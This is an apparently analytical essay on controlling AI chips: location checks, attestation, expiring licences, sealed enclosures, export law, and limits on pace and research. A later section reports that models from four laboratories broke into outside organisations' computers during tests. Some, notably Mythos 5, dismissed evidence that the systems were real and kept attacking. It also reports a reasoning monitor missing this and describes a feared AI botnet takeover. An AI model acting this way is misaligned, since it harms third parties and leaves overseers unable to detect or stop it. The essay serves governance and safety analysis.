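If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light travels 300,000 km per second, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. (Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so the chip is probably within 1,000 km, but only the larger figure holds for every kind of connection.) If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, because even the southern tip of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away.

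The same reply to a server in Hanoi would prove much less. Hanoi is under 150 km from the Chinese border, so the reply would have to arrive in less than a millisecond to rule out China.

A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer, so an honest owner with a poor connection may fail the location check. A chip in Shanghai can't appear to be in Singapore unless someone has extracted its key and uses another device to reply.

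*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could run such a system for several years for less than $1 million in total. The method has worked in demonstrations on Nvidia's H100. Google reportedly already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres in a similar way to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

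A smuggler can keep a chip offline, and then officials learn only that it has stopped replying. That is still useful, because at present investigators may not find out about a diverted rack until somebody sees it in Shanghai. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests using the results to decide where to send investigators, and a seller could refuse further orders from a customer whose chips repeatedly stop replying.

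Location checks don't stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, however. Chips in Malaysia that are rented to a Chinese company would pass, because they are where they should be. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies get more than twice as much compute from rented chips as from smuggled ones.

### Signed evidence from the chip

Attestation is a signed record that a chip produces of what it is running. Nvidia already offers a limited form of it in Fleet Intelligence, its software for managing large numbers of chips. A program on the server collects measurements of the chip's built-in software, and the chip signs them with a key that only it holds. An Nvidia service then compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

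A pass proves that the chip is genuine and its built-in software is unaltered. This would help against replica servers like those alleged in the Supermicro case, because a replica has no genuine key to sign the reply.

But a pass doesn't reveal which AI model the chip is running. To prove that, the developer would have to run its work in a sealed area of the chip that even the owner can't read or change. The chip could then sign a statement that a training run stayed below some limit, or that a model had gone through a particular safety test, without revealing the weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says this needs more research before regulators could rely on it. On the H100, each sealed area covers only one processor, whereas frontier training uses thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into the sealed areas on Intel's ordinary processors.

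### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring its chips. The software can estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia stressed that the software could observe chips but not change their settings, and said its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

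Smugglers can decline to install optional software, so it is unlikely to catch them, as Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. But in November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began to require its monitoring software from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They will have to use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits.

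The software covered just over 100,000 processors at the time, less than 2 per cent of the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Nvidia hasn't said what happens to a neocloud that doesn't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A front company that claims to be buying servers for its own use presumably wouldn't count as a neocloud.

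Congress may soon go further with the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion to countries such as China. A House committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026. On 3 December the last senior lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

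The Act is milder than the phrase "chip tracking" suggests. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms. One is "periodic on-site audits", so Commerce could enforce the law without any location checks. Rehman has no legal training but makes the good practical objection that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move things before the inspectors arrive.

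The committee's version also didn't require remote shut-off, and it let Commerce waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The original draft excluded consumer hardware, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. That makes sense if the goal is to keep large clusters out of China, but it exempts gaming cards that can run models as good as last year's best.

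The chip industry's main trade group, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed Foster's account, but by the end of the month the company was requiring a version of the technology from its own customers.

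Trade groups also wanted proof that the technology works at a global scale before any law required it. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, replies that nobody can test it at that scale without deploying it. Commerce has a good reason to choose location checks over inspections. A study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September that location checks were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026).

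None of this would let officials switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. He had already told Reuters in 2025 that unlicensed chips shouldn't be able to start up (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*).

### Licences that run out

One design, described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, would work like this:

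1. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends the number to a licensing authority.
2. The authority writes a licence that contains the number and allows a certain amount of work, then signs it.
3. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its circuits. The random number stops the owner from using one licence twice.
4. A counter runs down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops until it gets a new licence.

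The designer would divide this job among thousands of small blocks of circuitry, each controlling something essential, so that disabling one block would achieve nothing. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up half a per cent of the transistors on an H100. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, blocks this small are unlikely to leave room for good defences against tampering. In RAND's version, a chip with an expired licence would keep working at 1 per cent of its normal speed. If all 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took into China had this feature and their licences expired, they would do the work of 6,600.

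Licences would solve the problem of chips that don't report, because a smuggler who kept a chip offline would eventually lose the use of it. The longer the licence, the more the smuggler could do before then. At the speed DeepSeek achieved when it trained V3, a stolen cluster of 2,500 H100s with 90 days of licensed work left could train a similar model in about 47 days. With 30 days left, it would get about two-thirds of the way through. But shorter licences would make honest owners more dependent on the authority, since any failure there would stop their chips sooner.

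A licence limits how much work a chip does, whatever the work is for. The authority would still need another way to learn who has the chip and what they are doing with it.

### Slower links

Chips could also limit the speed of their connections to other chips. Under one proposal, chips in an approved group could exchange data with each other at full speed, but with anything outside the group at less than 1 gigabyte per second, compared with 900 gigabytes per second over the fastest links on an H100. Such a cap would be the least intrusive limit on use because it would need no licensing authority and no reports on the owner.

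Limiting the speed of connections between pods might not achieve much, because developers are learning to train models over slow connections. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model, were spread over three continents and combined their results only once every 38 minutes. At one byte per weight, that means sending 10 gigabytes, which takes ten seconds at the proposed limit. Each pod would still need enough memory for the whole model, so small pods might stop the largest training runs. But slow links wouldn't stop anyone from running a separate copy of a finished model in each pod, and about 20 H100s are enough for a copy of Kimi K3.

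### A sealed box around the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would combine several of these mechanisms. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure, and all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor. It could count operations, check the chip's location, enforce a licence and keep a digital fingerprint of the training data. If the enclosure detected an intrusion, it would erase its secret keys and could burn out fuses to disable the chip permanently.

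A single enclosure lets designers concentrate their defences in one place, but one serious flaw could then defeat all the rules at once. Nobody has yet published figures on how much the second processor would slow the chip. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and good physical protection to take several years.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated such mechanisms "near-term" if they need engineering but no fundamental research, "needs research" if they are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" if nobody has a clear way to build them.

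| Mechanism | What it proves or limits | What it leaves open | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by software | How far the chip can be from a known place | Who is using it, and for what | Near-term; Nvidia has since begun to require its version |
| Attestation of built-in software | That the chip is genuine and unaltered | Which model it runs | Near-term for regulators; already on sale for other purposes |
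| Attestation of a training run | That the developer ran what it declared | Whether the result is dangerous | Needs research |
| Expiring licence | How much work the chip does before renewal | What the work is | Needs research |
| Limits on links, built into chips | How many chips can work closely together | Training over slow links; separate copies | Speculative |
| FlexHEG | Several of the above | Work done on other chips | Needs research |

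The mechanisms that only report a chip's use are nearly ready, but most of those that limit it are not. One estimate is that a secure meter for counting a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread to enough chips. If chipmakers started in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Amodei expects the critical period for AI to come by 2030, so on his timetable these mechanisms would arrive too late.

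### Old chips, hostile owners and foreign makers

Nobody can add new circuits to a chip a customer already owns. A software update can help with some older chips, but Nvidia offers attestation in Fleet Intelligence only on Blackwell and Rubin processors, which leaves out the H100 and H200.

The chips in use today matter less each year to the race at the frontier. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, they will make up about 15 per cent of the total in two years and 2 per cent in four. But they don't get weaker, and as methods improve they can train and run better models. So they would remain a problem for anyone trying to prevent a particular dangerous capability.

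A government that owns a chip can spend as long as it likes taking it apart in a laboratory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* accepts that a capable state could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but argues that doing so for thousands of chips, one at a time, would be impractical. It therefore recommends a lower standard, under which tampering only has to leave evidence for inspectors, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use.

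Inspecting seals works well for a Malaysian data centre or a country that has signed a treaty, because inspectors can visit. No American inspector will ever examine the seals on chips smuggled into China, so those chips would have to resist attack on their own. The argument about numbers also covers only physical attacks, and a flaw in the chip's design might let an attacker defeat every chip of that model in the same way.

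Rules built into American-designed chips would not affect other countries' chips. The rules would still cover most new compute for now, because Huawei's output is tiny beside Nvidia's. But on Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make more than half as much compute in 2030 as Nvidia is making in 2026, and the secure meter would still not be widespread by then. Rules that buyers dislike could also send more of them to Huawei. Location checks are probably too minor a nuisance to sway many buyers, but a remote off-switch easily could.

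### Who holds the switch

Nvidia has argued against off-switches since at least August 2025, when it said they would give hackers a way into its chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The company also has a commercial reason to oppose them, since they could reduce its sales. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether even location features could serve as backdoors.

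This objection is weak against location checks. A system that only measures a delay gives an intruder nothing to switch off, and Nvidia has published the source code of its monitoring program so that customers can see what it collects. The objection is much stronger against licences, because someone who broke into the licensing authority might be able to shut down hospitals' computers as well as smugglers', and a government could do the same. Foreign buyers would have good reason to fear this after the June 2026 order cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models within hours.

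The danger of surveillance also depends on the mechanism. A location check reveals roughly where a chip is, which the seller should know anyway. A detailed log of computations could reveal a company's research plans or help a repressive government monitor its opponents. Big AI companies might also influence the licensing authority and use it to limit smaller competitors' access to compute.

FlexHEG's designers suggest that some decisions should need approval from most or all of a group of governments. That would make it harder for the US government to abuse the switch. But if every government had to agree, any one of them could block action against a real violation, and nobody has worked out what should happen when a government doesn't respond. The nuclear comparison doesn't help much either, because the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its members and can't turn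 off their reactors.

### Can a chip recognise a dangerous computation?

Chips do nearly all AI work by multiplying large tables of numbers. The same operations can be used to design a medicine or a poison, and their speed and power use don't show which.

Software that recognises AI training with 95 per cent accuracy can still be wrong about most of the jobs it flags. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs, 100 of which are AI training, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It will correctly flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others, so only about one flag in six is right. Even the correct flags are of limited use, because most AI training is harmless.

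Counting a chip's operations is more promising. If the chip keeps a secure total and its owner declares every job, an inspector can compare the two and check whether the undeclared operations are enough for a large secret training run. This works best for the biggest runs, because they take up so much of a cluster's time. It works badly for small changes to a finished model, which use too little computation for an inspector to notice. For example, training a model with 27 billion weights to stop refusing requests might take 50 examples of 1,000 tokens each. At six operations per weight per token, that is about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or eight seconds of work for one H100.

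A chip could control models more directly by running only those on an approved list. It would compute a fingerprint of a model's weights and block any model whose fingerprint wasn't on the list. It could also require an approved filter to run alongside the model and block dangerous questions. But even a small change to the weights produces a new fingerprint, so researchers would need approval for every experiment. The chip also couldn't allow other kinds of computation without restriction, because it can't distinguish a disguised model from the numbers in a weather simulation.

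*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes a compromise in which chips would cap the compute available for any work without such attestation. A cap high enough for a university laboratory would probably also let someone run one copy of an unapproved model. Preventing eight seconds of retraining would require a cap so low that the chip would be useless for almost everything else.

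## What control of hardware can do for safety in the leading laboratories

Export controls and guarded data centres keep AI away from outsiders, but by themselves they do nothing about the models built by companies that may lawfully buy every chip they can afford. In 2026, four of those companies disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computers during tests.

### Break-ins during tests

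OpenAI made the first disclosure in July, when it reported that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) at the end of the month. It later found a fourth incident. Meta disclosed a similar break-in in August, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. In September, it became public that Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems four months earlier. Google said the model had mistaken the systems for part of the test, according to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

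Part of the cause was a setup error. The people running Anthropic's tests told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but they had mistakenly left the machines connected. Reuters links incidents at all four companies to the same testing contractor, Irregular.

At first Anthropic also treated its incidents as mostly operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been misaligned too. They tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and recklessly carried on with the task. Claude Mythos 5 behaved the worst. When researchers re-ran it from points in the record with clearer signs that it was on the real internet, it usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

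Export controls could not have prevented any of this, because the companies were entitled to their chips. Better protection against theft would not have helped either, because nobody stole anything. Anthropic believes that properly isolated machines would have prevented its own incidents, and isolation is a physical control of hardware. But a company can isolate a model only while testing it or using it internally, because customers want models that can use the internet.

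Denying chips to other developers helps safety by limiting how many companies can train a very capable model. Such an accident can happen at any of these companies, so fewer companies means fewer accidents. Denying chips to others doesn't make an accident less likely at the companies that remain.

Controlling hardware could still help the leading laboratories indirectly. Chip controls could give them enough of a lead to slow down, governments could cap the compute used for training, and someone could have the power to stop a training run that goes wrong.

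### A lead to spend

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow the rate at which their models improve. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up AI research, and that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face as a coordinated group. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple to reveal much about problems such as deception.

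Pacing, as he calls it, would not halt training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Anthropic has committed itself to this already.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
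3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

If companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead over China before the third step works, Chinese developers will overtake them. So Amodei, in a passage Qian quotes, wants the lead to be "as large as possible". He asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

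Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind and keep going at full speed. If American companies slow to half speed, the Chinese developers catch up after 14 months. If the American companies slow only to three-quarters speed, it takes 28 months. In both cases, the slowdown has delayed American progress by seven months in total, which is the size of the original lead.

Seven months is well short of a year or two. By the earlier estimates, unreleased American models add about two months and ending all chip rental might add another two, which would bring the total close to a year. Existing chip controls account for perhaps three months of it.

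The lead might last longer than this estimate, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. If distillation puts them six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, then a slowdown by American laboratories would give them less to copy and slow them down as well. But as research speeds up, the same lead in compute amounts to fewer months, so the lead may be shrinking just when Amodei wants to use it.

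A lead over China is also of limited use to an American company whose main rivals are American. OpenAI matched one of Mythos Preview's results within weeks, so Anthropic could hardly pause for seven months just because Z.ai was far behind. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support, which seems unlikely soon. President Trump has called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026) and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). Chip controls could therefore give American companies a very large lead over China without any of them using it to slow down.

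### How far ahead is far enough?

Zilan Qian of GovAI replied to Amodei in December that no lead ever seems to be large enough. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard from several people that tighter export controls and measures against distillation would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down. None had a clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead the country needed to be.

Qian thinks the obstacle is psychological. Chinese models have tested months behind American ones all year, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win. They point to its engineers, data, factories, popular open models or electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and no amount of power makes up for missing chips. If people fear these other advantages, a longer lead in models won't reassure them. Qian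 expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

This objection is stronger against how others use Amodei's argument than against the argument itself. He wants companies to start slowing down now, within the lead they have. But he names no point at which the United States should stop trying to widen that lead, and others can use "as large as possible" to justify putting off a slowdown forever. The government could answer Qian by committing in advance to, for example, three months of extra testing for each new flagship model whenever the lead exceeds six months. It would also have to choose how to measure the lead, since estimates for mid-2026 ranged from six weeks to ten months.

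Some safety measures don't need a lead. Astral Codex Ten argues that the effect of safety regulation on the race with China is "too small to matter". That is probably true of admitting outside evaluators, which takes up some staff time, but clearly not of holding back a finished model for half a year.

Denying chips to China might also make the race more dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. Chinese leaders might see what Americans consider a safety margin as a reason to act soon. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt American AI projects, before the advantage became permanent. A lead is also worth little to a country that can't control its AI, and he points out that Amodei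 fears losing that control but assumes, when discussing China, that governments will keep it.

Chinese reactions to the essay were hostile. KPBS reports that a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who expects AI to match his own specialised programming within a year and regrets it. He keeps working because other companies would build the same thing without him, and because he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI with everyone.

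None of this proves that chip controls have made the race worse. Liu blames competition between companies, and he could make the same argument if DeepSeek were free to buy any chip. But his reasoning is very close to Amodei's. Each would prefer a slower race but thinks that slowing down unilaterally would leave the most powerful AI with people he trusts less.

### Why a cap on compute needs limits on research

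A cap on training compute, like the one in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, would slow everyone at once, so no country would need a lead before slowing down. Governments would need to know where nearly all the chips are. The cap would leave existing models in use, even flawed ones, and would become less effective as training methods improve.

Scher (2026) therefore argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that limits on chips and research have to go together, and asks how governments could check the limits on research. He cites a study which found that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic can do that much computation in a day and a half. The draft treaty would let anybody keep 16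 H100s without inspection, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

Small experiments can't fully test an idea, though, because many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and some of the most valuable improve large models much more than small ones. A secret group would eventually want a big cluster, and under the treaty inspectors would already be watching those. The inspectors could review the code of each training run for undeclared methods. So chip controls, which depend on the limits on research, would also help enforce those limits.

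Scher lists 28 possible measures in four groups:

| Target | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Rewards for whistleblowers, spying, searches at short notice | AI research needs few chips, so there is little to find |
| Declared laboratories | Resident auditors, AI that reviews code, registration of research plans | Inspectors must be sure they are seeing all the work |
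| Declared chips | Review of training methods, filters that detect AI research, lists of approved models | Chips that nobody has declared |
| Spread of methods and models | Secrecy for methods and data, tighter security for models that can do research | An important method may fit in a few sentences |

Several of these measures have precedents. The US financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. The United States has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a search of any site in another member country at short notice, and that country can't refuse. But no member has used that right, which suggests governments may hesitate to search each other's laboratories even when a treaty allows it.

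Making frontier AI research illegal would probably deter most people from doing it. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If better methods normally cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, a tenfold cut takes about two years. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, the same cut would take 21 years even at 10 per cent of the earlier effort, so a cap on compute could stay useful for much longer.

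That calculation assumes that people do the research. Once AI can do it, a secret project will need a capable model and enough chips to run the model and its experiments, but it will no longer have to recruit scarce experts, who might report it. Scher calls secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason. These limits would therefore be much easier to enforce if governments agreed on them before AI could replace human researchers.

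Some of the measures would also help a government that wanted to silence critics, such as software that records everything a researcher types or a power to search homes for forbidden experiments. Scher thinks whistleblower schemes carry little of this risk, but that many of the stronger measures would need careful safeguards.

### Stopping a run

A company can already switch off its own chips, and licences built into chips might one day let a government do the same. But somebody has to notice the problem first. Anthropic's models worked for between 10 and 34 hours in each run, which left plenty of time to stop them, but the company discovered the incidents only when it searched old records. One incident happened in January and was found in August. In late July, Irregular told the laboratories about the fault behind Gemini's break-ins, two months after the break-ins took place.

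A meter that counts a chip's operations would not have raised an alarm. In each of Anthropic's cases, a single copy of a model was working on a test the company had given it, so the amount of computation would have looked normal.

Software that watches what the model does has a better chance. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on these incidents, those that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Another kind, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to wrongly classify the real systems as simulated. A company that relied on such a monitor would not have known to use its off-switch.

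Monitoring AI models also requires chips. For example, Anthropic scanned 481 million records of its models' work for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A developer short of compute might have to choose between checking its models and serving its customers.

Switching off the developer's chips also does not undo the damage a model has already done elsewhere. If a group of models had built the botnet that Amodei fears, the hijacked computers would still need cleaning up, and any copies of the models on someone else's hardware would keep running.

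Halting a model does not fix its faults. The developer can delete the model or keep it locked up, but must change the training to make it behave better. Anthropic built a simulated version of the worst incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic thinks that changes to its training explain much of the improvement in how its models weigh evidence, although it never found a single cause of the original fault. The newer models caused harm only after correctly stating that the test was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave on real systems. A lead, a cap or an off-switch could give researchers more time to find out, but none of them would improve a model's aims.

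### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Both a worldwide slowdown and a treaty cap need China's cooperation. Trump and Xi discussed AI in September and again in Shenzhen in November, but their governments have agreed to very little in writing.

Before the September summit, chip controls were mainly a trade issue. The United States and China had a truce in which China kept supplying rare earths, the metals used in missiles and drones, in return for lower American tariffs. Tougher action on chips risked upsetting that truce, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. After the summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported that month.

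In November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's December article *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

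A dialogue and some spoken principles don't limit anyone's training runs or let inspectors into a data centre. The United States also kept tightening its chip controls, and released its rule on rented chips in the same month as the Shenzhen talks. The two governments still talk about AI safety despite the controls, but there is no sign yet that the controls have led China to accept limits.

The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company during a test and the laboratory noticed, the US government could quickly explain that the break-in was an accident and not an attack.
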